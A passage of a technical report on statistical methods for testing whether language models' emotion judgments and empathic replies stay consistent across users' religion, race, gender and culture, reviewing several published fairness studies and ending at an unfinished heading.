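Written replies may not provide a single number to subtract. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only a measure of how similar two replies are. The builder collects several replies to each version and checks whether replies to different versions differ more than replies to the same version. The builder then pools the replies and repeatedly divides them at random into two groups, making the same comparison each time. If few random divisions produce a difference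 as large as the original one, the change in identity probably altered the replies.

Three replies per version are too few for this test. There are only ten ways to divide six replies into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. Five replies per version allow 126 divisions and a p-value as low as 0.008. A similarity measure may also miss a change in warmth if the advice stays the same, so empathy ratings are still necessary.

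### Showing that a difference is small

A test that finds no significant difference between groups does not prove invariance, because it may have included too few stories to detect a difference. In an equivalence test, the builder starts by assuming that the groups differ by a meaningful amount and has to find evidence against that assumption.

Equivalence testing requires a margin, δ, which is the smallest difference that would matter. In the most common version, two one-sided tests, the groups count as equivalent if the entire 90% confidence interval for the average difference lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure uses two tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% error rate.

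The table applies a 3-point margin to four invented results, all with the same standard deviation between stories as in the example above.

| Stories | Average difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | −3.8 to 5.8 | No | Not shown |
| 40 | 0.4 | −0.7 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 5.0 | 3.9 to 6.1 | Yes | No |

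The first two results look the same in an ordinary significance test, but only the second is evidence that the groups are treated alike on average. The test with 400 stories detects a real difference that is too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports results of this kind. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 percentage points, well inside the margin of 10.

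#### Choosing the margin

The builder has to set the margin before seeing the results, because a small change in it can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model designs and found five pairs equivalent with a margin of 0.02 and all ten with a margin of 0.03. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) includes the threshold in the written definition of each test, along with the model's version and settings. This makes the threshold harder to adjust afterwards, but doesn't show what it should be.

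The benchmark's builder can show people pairs of replies whose empathy ratings differ by varying amounts and find the smallest difference at which most people prefer the higher-rated reply. This can help set the threshold for a difference that matters. For ratings of emotion, the builder could ask what would change in practice, for instance whether a counsellor would respond differently to someone whose hurt was rated 60 instead of 55.

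A strict margin needs more data. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) tests whether a speech-analysis system is equally accurate across groups of speakers, with a margin of 2 percentage points. Even when the researchers split recordings at random into halves of 1,280, sampling noise could make the confidence interval too wide for that margin. In the envy example, if the true average difference were zero, a builder would need about 18 stories for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points, and about 145 to show it within 1 point.

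Extra runs can't replace extra stories, and neither can extra fillings of one template. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) similarly distinguishes the noise that more training runs reduce from the noise that a larger test set reduces.

#### Equivalence on average

Groups can be equivalent on average even if the model treats them differently in many stories. In the result with 400 stories, the average is well inside the margin, but the scores for nearly half of the stories would still shift by more than 3 points in either direction. A Muslim user in one of those situations would not benefit from an opposite error in someone else's situation. The builder can set a second limit in advance, for example that no more than one story in ten may shift by over 3 points, and rerun the stories with shifts close to 3 points until it is clear which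 side they fall on.

### Testing many groups

Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Ten religious groups make 45 pairs, and testing each pair on four emotions takes 180 tests. If religion had no effect, about nine would still be significant at the usual 5% level. This is one reason to doubt the single outlier in JaEm-ST.

Several methods correct for this. Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for each one. Holm's method uses that threshold for the smallest p-value, then divides 0.05 by one fewer test for each next-smallest p-value, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Both limit the chance of any false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It ranks the p-values from m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that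 is no greater than 0.05 × its rank / m, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Findings** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

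Benjamini–Hochberg suits an early search for groups that deserve a closer look, since a few false leads do little harm. Holm is safer for a published claim that a model mistreats a particular group, and it detects every difference that Bonferroni would. A claim that *all* groups are equivalent needs no correction if every pair must pass, because one failure defeats the claim.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a fairness audit whose outcome is a sum of money, tested whether answers drifted during a run. Three of 32 tests were significant before Holm's correction, and none were afterward.

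The same audit shows why missing answers should be compared separately. Claude failed on 0.73% of the cases with minority names and 0.27% of those with majority names. Both rates are low, but if a model refuses to discuss the most painful stories for one group, the averages for that group will cover only the milder ones. The audit also repeated its tests on five models after five weeks, because a company can change a model without changing its name. For the same reason, a finding of invariance should include the date of the test.

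### Gender and the choice of emotion

Most published studies of empathy and identity use only part of this procedure. An early study, *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024), used 7,586 events that people had reported in an international survey, such as a serious argument with someone dear to them. The researchers told five models to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel. The models were GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three versions of Llama 2, all now old.

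The models chose anger 13,173 times for men and 7,042 times for women, and sadness 6,886 times for men and 10,635 times for women. The paired results, unlike these totals, show how often a model changed its answer to the same event. When a model chose anger for a man, it also chose anger for a woman 53% of the time and otherwise chose emotions such as sadness, fear and hurt.

The differences were too large to be random variation between runs. They appeared in every model and were largest in Llama 2, whose largest version chose anger 3,270 times for men and 645 times for women.

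Because the people in the survey had also reported their emotions, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues could check whether the pattern reflected real differences between men and women, and they found that it did not. In one comparison, when the models chose anger, they were right 51% of the time for men and 81% for women, but they identified 93% of the men's anger and only 49% of the women's. They attributed anger to men too readily and often missed it in women. A test of invariance alone would have detected the difference but not the two kinds of error behind it.

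### Shared identity and the strength of emotion

Hou and colleagues varied the identities of both the model and the experiencer, and had the models rate the emotion's intensity from 0 to 100. They used people's descriptions of 6,050 events that had made them feel one of 12 emotions, and each prompt named the emotion. The study covered 18 names for four racial or ethnic groups, 21 nationalities, five religions and seven versions of the prompt. Each of the four models gave about 37 million answers.

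The researchers first averaged the ratings over all events for each pair of identities, with p as the perceiver (the identity given to the model) and e as the experiencer. They then put these averages in standardised units and compared pairs from the same group with pairs from different groups:

M(p, e) = (average rating for p and e − μ) / σ

gap score = mean of M over same-group pairs − mean of M over different-group pairs

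Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the averages for that model, kind of identity and prompt. A positive score means the model attributes stronger emotion to people who share its assigned identity.

Dividing by σ makes the score hard to interpret. With only two groups, a model that gives an average of 90 to people in its own group and 10 to people in the other has a σ of 40 and a gap score of 80 / 40 = 2. A model that gives 50.1 and 49.9 also scores 2, because σ is 0.1. Multiplying the score by σ, which Hou and colleagues report separately, recovers the gap in points. The table gives this gap for their standard prompt.

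| Model | Race or ethnicity: score | In points | Nationality: score | In points | Religion: score | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 | 26.6 | 2.40 | 29.4 | 1.97 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 | 5.2 | 1.09 | 1.5 | 1.26 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.3 | −0.19 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B looks about three times as biased as Mistral-7B by its gap score for race, but its gap in points is 40 times as large. The conclusion that language models in general show human-like empathy gaps depends heavily on this one small model. Two of the others have gaps of less than a point, which nobody would notice in practice.

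The standardised score also hides the effect of the prompt. When Hou and colleagues rewrote the narrative in the third person and put the emotion into it, Llama-3.1-8B's score for race fell only from 1.73 to 1.62, but the gap fell by more than half, from 26.6 points to 12.6.

To test for significance, the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of each grid of averages 10,000 times. For religion, the scores of Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B were within the range that shuffling produced. The researchers also compared individual pairs of identities using paired t-tests with a Bonferroni correction. With thousands of events per pair, these tests can detect differences too small to matter, so the size of a difference in points is more informative than the number of significant results.

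A small average gap does not establish invariance here either. Mistral-7B's average gap for nationality was only 0.5 points, but its rating for one combination of nationalities was 5.3 points below its overall mean. Missing answers are also a problem. Under two prompts that told the model to follow its assigned identity strictly, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rates for race were 43% and 54%, and the researchers excluded the events it refused.

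All these gaps also depend on assigning the model an identity, such as white or Muslim, and a chatbot without one may behave differently.

### Users who say who they are

Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, tested a situation closer to ordinary use, in which users state their own identity. Each description could include one of eight cultural regions, one of four genders and one of six age groups. Any of these attributes could be left out, giving 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 descriptions. A user introduced themselves with one of these, then described one of 300 events from the survey that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had used. Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash named the user's emotion in one task and wrote a reply in the other.

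Malik and colleagues call the first task "affective empathy" and the second "cognitive empathy". In this report's terms, naming the emotion tests cognitive empathy, and the second task measures how much empathy a reply expresses.

They estimated an average treatment effect for each attribute, meaning the average change in the model's output when the attribute is added. They did this in two ways. One compares a user who states only that attribute with a user who states nothing. The other adds the attribute to every combination of the remaining attributes and averages the changes:

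effect alone = average of [Y(event, attribute) − Y(event, nothing)]

effect in combination = average of [Y(event, attribute, others) − Y(event, others)]

Y is the score of the model's answer. The second average is more realistic, since people have an age, a gender and a culture at once. But opposite effects can cancel out, as in any signed average. For example, "male" might raise perceived anger for young users and lower it for old ones.

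#### Recognising the emotion

The models rarely named the emotion that people had reported. Malik and colleagues give their accuracy as 0.12 to 0.18, although their detailed results range from 0.13 for Gemini to 0.19 for GPT-4o Mini. Accuracy was low partly because the scoring was strict. The survey used seven emotion words, but the models could answer with any word, so "upset" was marked wrong if the person had said "anger".

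To measure smaller changes, the researchers looked up each answer in a dictionary that rates words for eight basic emotions from 0 to 1. "Angry", for example, has an anger rating of 0.824. Several of the effects they describe differ from those in their own tables:

| Effect | In the text or summary | In the detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Confucian culture on anger | About 0.40 lower | 0.006 to 0.047 lower |
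| Male gender on anger | About 0.020 higher | About 0.020 higher in two models, close to zero in the other two |
| Age 55 or over on exploring feelings, for Llama | 0.667 lower | 0.206 lower |

The figure of 0.40 probably has a misplaced decimal point, and it makes the effect look about ten times as large as it was. For Llama, the actual drop in anger was 0.035. Changing 13 of the 300 answers from "angry" to a word with no anger rating would be enough to produce that drop. Such a change may matter to those 13 users, but it doesn't support the claim that identity profoundly shapes how models recognise emotion.

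#### Replying to the user

The replies changed much more. Malik and colleagues scored them with EPITOME, whose score for exploring the person's feelings runs from 0 to 2. Replies to users who stated a Confucian culture scored lower on exploration than replies to users who stated nothing. The difference was 0.84 points for GPT-4o Mini, 0.71 for DeepSeek, 0.61 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemini.

Some of this drop could come from mentioning any culture at all, but exploration was also lower for Confucian users than for English-speaking ones, by 0.77 points for GPT-4o Mini, 0.68 for Llama, 0.55 for DeepSeek and 0.24 for Gemini. This is the study's most convincing evidence of unequal treatment, because the gap appears in all four models and exceeds a quarter of the scale in three.

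Adding age and gender reduced the Confucian effect in three models. For GPT-4o Mini, it fell from 0.84 to 0.43. But for Gemini it grew from 0.23 to 0.42, so a builder can't assume that testing one attribute at a time gives the largest effect.

The smaller effects need more caution. The study ran at a temperature of 0. Its 18 attributes, 11 scores and four models give 792 single-attribute effects, and about 40 of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The reply scores also depend on the classifier. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used both EPITOME's classifier and GPT-5-mini to score the same replies from a smaller Llama model. For conveying understanding, the classifier gave an average of 0.46 out of 2 and GPT-5-mini gave 1.88.

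### Results from 2026 models

*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. Each model played 12 people defined by age, race and gender, such as a 25-year-old Black man, and rated each person's reaction to 600 news headlines on six scales, including happy to unhappy and calm to angry. The models saw each headline both with and without a label stating whether it was true.

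This study handled noise better than the earlier ones. The researchers ran every prompt six times, with the three answer options in a different order each time, and kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed. They compared people on the same headlines and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 368 effects.

After correction, 84 comparisons between Black and White people were significant, and in 82 of them the model attributed the more negative reaction to the Black person. The pattern also held for headlines unrelated to race. The 84 comparisons are not independent, because they share the same headlines and models, but such a consistent direction is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect evidently persists in recent models, at least in small ones that have to act out an identity. It may not carry over to the different task of reading someone else's feelings, as in Maya's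 story.

If a model's answers depend more on the order of the options for one group than for another, discarding unstable answers will hide that difference, so the builder should compare how many answers are discarded for each group. AlDahoul and colleagues warn that their non-significant results don't establish equal treatment.

### The same message in another language

Language is often closely tied to identity, but changing it requires translating the whole message rather than swapping one word. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) translated 100 messages from people seeking support into 30 languages and collected replies from 12 models. They translated the replies back into English and used classifiers trained on EPITOME data to judge whether each one expressed warmth, conveyed understanding and explored feelings. A reply counted as consistent only if all three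 judgments matched those for the same model's English reply.

GPT-4o was consistent 82% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 45%. These figures look low because consistency required three matches. If the three were independent, GPT-4o's 82% would correspond to about 94% agreement on each, and Llama's 45% to about 77%. Consistency was lower for languages written in Indian scripts than for those written in the Latin alphabet (77% versus 86% for GPT-4o, and 36% versus 53% for Llama).

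Like a mean absolute difference, these percentages show that replies changed but not which users received less empathy. They also lack a baseline for how often two English replies to the same message would match. If Llama's English replies matched each other only 60% of the time, much of its inconsistency would be random variation between runs.

Translation may explain some of the rest. Native speakers of ten languages confirmed that the translations kept the factual content of other replies, but nobody checked whether they kept the empathy. A builder can estimate this error by translating English replies into each language and back, then scoring them again. Gupta and colleagues did this for factual content and found that 86% to 94% of it survived the round trip. If translation alone changes the empathy scores of replies in Tamil more than those in Spanish, part of the apparent gap between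 Tamil and Spanish speakers comes from translation.

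## Deciding when identity should change the answer

When a model's answer changes with a character's identity, the change may come from a stereotype or from a correct reading of the story, and its size doesn't show which. Maya's religion has no obvious bearing on how she feels about losing a promotion to a friend. But suppose Sara is leaving her job after ten years, and her colleagues order only roast pork for her farewell lunch. This looks like a generous send-off if Sara is Catholic, but if she is Muslim, she probably doesn't eat pork, and people who have known her for a decade have overlooked that. A model that describes Sara as touched in both versions would pass an invariance test but probably be wrong about the version in which she is Muslim.

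### Reasons to treat identities alike

Invariance is attractive mainly because a builder can test for it without determining what Maya feels. The test can also expose stereotypes that an answer key based on annotators' votes would reward.

The test is also easy to run, because a program can swap the group in thousands of prompts and check whether the outputs change, without anyone considering the history or social setting of each case. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives this convenience as one reason fairness research has relied so heavily on the test.

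Some people also prefer invariance. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, varied names, countries, dialect and similar features in short messages and asked crowdworkers what they expected of the suggested replies. Those who wanted the same replies for everyone thought adapting was unnecessary, too difficult for a system to do well, or likely to involve false assumptions. Those who wanted replies to adapt mentioned social norms, cultural differences and accommodating the sender's way of writing.

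The worry about difficulty should fade as models improve, but false assumptions are a more lasting worry, because even with a perfect understanding of Islam, the word "Muslim" isn't enough to determine how devout Sara is.

### Passing without understanding anyone

A model can pass an invariance test by not detecting who people are, or by giving everyone the same answer. Garg and colleagues tried both approaches on a classifier that scores how likely a comment is to be toxic. In the first, they replaced the identity words on a list with a single placeholder. In the second, they penalised the classifier during training whenever its outputs differed between a comment and the same comment with a different identity word.

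| Comment | Original classifier | Identity words hidden | Penalty for differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some people are gay" | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| "Some people are straight" | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Both comments are harmless. Hiding the identity words removed the gap, but the classifier then rated both as probably toxic, including the one it had previously rated correctly. The penalty also removed the gap, but it gave sensible scores. Someone who saw only the gaps could not tell these two classifiers apart.

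But the classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that swapping the group should have changed the answer in 27 of these, as with comments that are insulting only because of the group they name. The penalized classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, but none of those were of this kind.

Garg and colleagues hoped to avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where they expected few such cases. But the penalty also affected how the classifier treated toxic comments, where its average gap fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Likewise, training a model to ignore religion in stories like Maya's could also make it ignore religion in stories like Sara's.

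### Stating the fact that identity suggests

Sara's religion matters to the story mainly because it suggests what she eats. A builder can therefore write versions that state this directly and see whether the model stops relying on her religion. Here are invented ratings of Sara's hurt from 0 to 100:

| What the story adds | Catholic Sara | Muslim Sara |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 60 |
| "Sara often eats pork" | 10 | 15 |
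| "Sara has never eaten pork" | 60 | 65 |

This model uses religion as a clue about diet and largely ignores it once the story makes the person's diet clear. A rating of 55 for the Muslim Sara who often eats pork would have meant that the model gave her religion more weight than the story's details about her.

Some difference in the last row is defensible. Colleagues could more easily have guessed that a Muslim woman doesn't eat pork, so she may take the oversight more personally. The builder can now ask whether that reason justifies a five-point difference, which is easier than deciding whether religion should matter in general.

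### What a group average says about one person

One way to judge whether a difference is justified is to compare it with how the groups actually differ. Malik and colleagues checked the changes they measured against published research on emotion and found only a loose match. The research suggests, for example, that women feel emotions more intensely than men and that men express anger more often. The models followed the expected gender pattern in four of eight settings. Survey data showed the most anger in African-Islamic countries, but the models didn't reproduce this.

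A closer match would not necessarily have been better. Suppose women rate their hurt after some event at 60 on average and men at 55, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen woman reports more hurt than a randomly chosen man only 57% of the time. A model that predicts 57.5 for everyone has a typical error (root mean square) of 20.2, compared with 20.0 for a model that predicts each group's own average. The second model is barely more accurate, but it predicts that every man is less hurt than a woman would be.

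The objection is weaker when the groups differ a lot. If Muslims in Sara's position averaged 60 and Catholics 10, with the same spread, using the group average would cut the typical error from 32 to 20. A model that ignored religion here would discard useful evidence. It should still stop using the average as soon as the person says something that contradicts it.

The average must also reflect how people from different groups would react to the same event, since that is what an identity-swapped pair tests. A survey of how much anger people in a region feel doesn't show this, because the results depend partly on how often they have cause to be angry.

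Malik and colleagues also found signs that the models were responding to a group more than to a person. The words "filial" and "piety" were among those that set Llama's replies to Confucian users apart, as were "modesty" for African-Islamic users and "grog" for English-speaking users. The researchers concluded that replies to some cultures overemphasised the cultural setting at the expense of emotional depth. They leave open whether everyone should get the same empathic reply or a personalised one.

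### Different thresholds for different groups

Formánek and Sotolář allow for such cases in JaEm-ST. If a group prefers a certain type of response and a metric measures it, the builder can set a separate threshold for that metric and group. For instance, a reply might generally need a score of 1.0 out of 2 for exploring feelings, but only 0.5 for a group whose members find personal questions intrusive. Their own experiment didn't use any such thresholds.

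Setting different thresholds for different groups is reasonable, but it can excuse the bias the test is supposed to find. Malik and colleagues measured much less exploration in replies to Confucian users. A benchmark builder who saw those results and then lowered the threshold for Confucian users would turn a failure into a pass. Builders should set thresholds before testing any model and base them on what members of each group say they want.

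Even then, a threshold treats the group's members as if they agreed. If 60% of them prefer fewer questions, a model that asks everyone fewer questions doesn't suit the other 40%. Benchmark items could instead have the user say what kind of support they want, and test whether the model follows that request for every identity.

Thresholds also test whether each group's score reaches a minimum, not whether the scores are equal. With the same threshold of 1.0 for both groups, a model that averages 1.1 for one and 1.9 for the other passes for both. A benchmark builder who cares about this difference has to report the scores as well as the passes.

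### What should stay the same

"The answer" can mean several things, and a builder may want some of them to stay constant while others change. The table applies five possible meanings to Maya and Sara.

| What stays the same | Reasonable for Maya? | Reasonable for Sara? | How a poor model could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The emotion label | Yes | No | Choose the same emotion for everyone |
| The intensity of the emotion | Yes, within a margin | No | Rate everyone near the middle |
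| The wording of the reply | No, this is too strict | No | Send everyone a stock reply |
| The quality of the reply | Yes | Yes | Reply equally badly to everyone |
| Accuracy against people's own reports | Yes | Yes | Be equally wrong about everyone |

Requiring identical wording is too strict even for Maya, since two replies can give the same comfort in different words. Only the last two standards, equal quality and equal accuracy, suit both stories. Equal quality lets a model congratulate one Sara and sympathise with the other, as long as it serves both equally well. Equal accuracy lets it attribute different feelings to them, as long as it is right about both equally often.

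These two standards also require someone to judge which reply is good or report what they felt, which the builder was trying to avoid. The standards that need no such judgement fail for Sara.

A more basic requirement is that every version gets a reply. Lucy and colleagues found that existing systems offered no suggestions for some messages, including those that mentioned the vast majority of country names.

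### Equal accuracy

Suppose two people from different groups describe being left out of a family event. They report their hurt as 70 and 40 out of 100. Four models estimate it from their messages:

| Model | Estimates | Gap between estimates | Errors | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 and 70 | 0 | 0 and +30 | 15 |
| B | 68 and 42 | 26 | −2 and +2 | 2 |
| C | 50 and 20 | 30 | −20 and −20 | 20 |
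| D | 90 and 20 | 70 | +20 and −20 | 20 |

Model A looks perfectly fair if the builder compares only its estimates, but it is exactly right about one person and badly wrong about the other. Model B's estimates differ by 26, and both are nearly right, so the gap reflects a real difference between these two people.

Equal errors aren't enough either. Models C and D are both off by 20 points for each person, so neither is more accurate for one person than for the other, but both are much worse than B. Model D also overestimates one person's hurt and underestimates the other's, which can't be seen from the size of the errors alone. A builder should report the average error for each group both with and without the plus and minus signs.

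The two people wrote different messages about different events, so they are not an identity-swapped pair. A model may do worse on one group because its members wrote less openly or used the scale differently. The comparison therefore requires many people from each group, and human readers should make the same estimates from the same messages. If the readers also do worse on the same group, the messages or the scale may be partly responsible, although the readers could share the model's blind spots.

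#### Accuracy with one key for everyone

Some comparisons of accuracy don't test this. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a large Llama model identified emotions less accurately when told to answer as a member of an underrepresented group. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, which were the same for every identity. With no assigned identity, the model chose the correct emotion from 135 words only 15.2% of the time, but the correct category from six broad ones 87.1% of the time.

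The correct answer was the same for every identity, so accuracy could differ only if the model's answers changed. The test therefore measures invariance, although it is presented as a test of accuracy. It shows that identity affected the model's answers, but not whether real members of those groups would have felt what GPT-4o intended.

Garg and colleagues explain that equal accuracy across groups and invariance can each hold without the other. In a benchmark where all the Muslim characters appear at weddings and all the Catholic characters at work, a model could answer every item correctly and still give different answers if the characters' religions were swapped. Another model could ignore religion but understand only the work situations, and so be accurate only for the Catholic characters.

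#### Checking whether identity helps

A benchmark builder who has real messages and the writers' own reports of their feelings can combine the two tests. The model estimates each writer's feelings with no identity given, with the writer's true identity, and with a false one. If the true identity makes the estimates more accurate and the false one makes them less accurate, the model is getting some useful information from identity. If both identities change the estimates without improving them, the changes are harder to defend.

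The benefit may be small for ordinary messages, since knowing the writers' age, gender and race didn't help the models that Li and colleagues tested. But probably few of the social media posts in that study resembled the example of Sara's lunch, so a builder should look separately at messages where identity plausibly matters.

### A benchmark for noticing differences

Wang and colleagues built a test that penalises models for treating groups alike when they shouldn't. They first reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed groups should be treated the same, so a model that ignored group differences would do well on them. Only three both required a model to notice differences and specified clearly what it should do about them.

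Their own suite has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them alike. One question asks which headgear a shop with a no-hats rule might forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion. Another asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest, and a matching question asks about a tiara.

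Four sets are descriptive, with questions about facts such as law or employment statistics. The other four are normative, so their answers depend on a value. One of these is about whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black or White Americans into an occupation. In its answer key, yes is correct when the work is well paid and the group is underrepresented in it, which many people would dispute. Wang and colleagues accept this and recommend that users choose the sets whose values they share instead of averaging all eight.

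#### The two scores

The scores come from counting a model's answers:

| Question type | Chooses the first group | Chooses the second group | Treats them alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups differ, and the first is correct | A | B | C |
| Groups should be treated alike | D | E | F |

Difference awareness is the share of the first type that the model gets right. Contextual awareness measures how often the model is right to distinguish between groups:

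DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

Suppose a model's counts are 600, 50 and 350 in the first row and 100, 100 and 800 in the second. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000 = 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 100 + 100) = 0.75. Random guessing scores one third on both measures.

Neither score is very useful alone. A model that always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever the groups differ, scores 1.00 on difference awareness but 0.50 on contextual awareness. A model that distinguishes groups in only ten cases, all correctly, scores 0.01 on difference awareness and 1.00 on contextual awareness.

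#### What the models did

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on two established fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on either of the new measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

Prompts meant to reduce bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to neither sex. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised difference awareness on the normative questions but generally lowered contextual awareness, because the models also distinguished groups where they shouldn't have.

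These scores can depend heavily on the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B's difference awareness on the occupation questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 combinations of prompts. A test using a single prompt could therefore have made the model appear almost unable to recognize differences or very good at it. The scores were averages over repeated runs, so randomness in the model's answers is unlikely to explain the range.

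#### Asking first whether identity matters

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can recognise differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. They had ten models first decide whether group membership mattered and then answer the question. Of the five methods they compared, this one produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

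The improvement sometimes had a serious drawback. The table gives results for the occupation questions. The middle column can be calculated from the other two, because each type makes up half of the questions.

| Model and method | Correct when groups differ | Correct when they should be treated alike | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, answering directly | 77% | 44% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, in two steps | 90% | 14% | 52% |
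| GPT-5.6 Luna, with the first step answered for it | 92% | 80% | 86% |
| GLM-5.1, answering directly | 12% | 99% | 55% |
| GLM-5.1, in two steps | 79% | 63% | 71% |
| GLM-5.1, with the first step answered for it | 79% | 91% | 85% |

GLM-5.1 treated the groups alike almost every time until the extra step made it consider treating them differently. GPT-5.6 Luna already treated them differently too often, and the extra step made this worse. It classified group membership as relevant in 97% of the questions, when it was relevant in only 50%.

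Both models did well on these questions when the researchers supplied the correct answer to the first step, so much of the difficulty was in recognising which situations call for a distinction. The exceptions were two of the four question sets, where even a wrong answer to the first step made little difference to the final one.

### Replies to three kinds of pairs

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model writes more warmly to one person than to another. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, published in October 2026, Demir and colleagues collected 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (Black or White) or gender (female or male). GPT-5.6 Sol sorted them into three classes, following a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts:

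| Class | Pairs | Desired behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the attribute where it is relevant | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

The agnostic class is a useful addition to empathy benchmarks. If a widower asks how to mark the anniversary of his wife's death, a good reply might mention his religion or leave it out, and a benchmark shouldn't penalise a model for either.

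For invariant pairs, judges score each reply from 0 to 4 on four rubrics: whether the substance would stay the same for the other group, whether the reply assumes the same competence, whether its tone is neutral, and whether it avoids unrequested remarks about identity. In Maya's case, judges would mark down a reply that sends only one version of her to a religious leader or assumes that only one version can handle her own career.

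The rubrics for dependent pairs penalise superficial adaptation. To give a high score for using the attribute, the judge must name the specific claim or recommendation that makes the reply better. Restating the attribute doesn't count. A reply to Sara that begins "As a Muslim woman, you must be hurt" would earn little, but one that recognises her colleagues forgot what she doesn't eat would earn more. A tone that follows a stereotype, such as more reassurance for women, gets at most 1 out of 4 for tone.

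The three language models used as judges agreed only modestly, with an average weighted kappa of 0.26 on invariant pairs. Kappa is lower partly because most scores were near the top of the scale, but individual ratings are still too noisy to rely on.

#### How training widened the differences

Demir and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on conversations that mentioned no people. They then applied a common form of preference training, in which the model learns to write replies that get higher scores from a second model, the reward model. The reward rose, but the scores on all four rubrics fell. The difference between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, also grew.

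The reward model was partly responsible. In 69% of comparisons, it scored the same reply higher when the prompt described the user as White, and in 74%, when the prompt described the user as male. The average advantage was about 0.24 points for both. This constant advantage doesn't affect training, because the method compares only replies to the same prompt.

The scores include a bonus for replies tailored to the user's race. Replies that the model had written for White users gained 0.33 points under the White prompt, while those written for Black users gained 0.15. Half of that difference, about 0.09 points, is the bonus. The bonus for gender was about 0.15 points. Training on such scores teaches a model to write differently for each group, even when the request has nothing to do with race or gender.

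One of several remedies the researchers tried was to make the model's predictions for each next word similar under both prompts. This worked well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on written replies. When asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, the model advised a White user to diversify their income and invest, but told a Black user to look for help from Black-led institutions and churches.

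The most successful remedy compared the quality of the replies instead of their wording. It swapped the group words in replies written for one person, scored them under the other person's prompt, and penalised differences in the average score. This reduced the harm but didn't restore the starting model's invariance. The starting model was unhelpful, though, so its invariance was of little use to users.

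The researchers also trained models on a mixture of classes, applying the remedies only to the invariant pairs. This improved replies to the invariant pairs and kept the quality of replies to the dependent pairs. However, the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as much as it did without the remedies, and the most successful remedy lowered accuracy on questions that required a distinction. Selective invariance seems partly achievable, at least in a small model and for two attributes.

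#### Who decides which pairs are which

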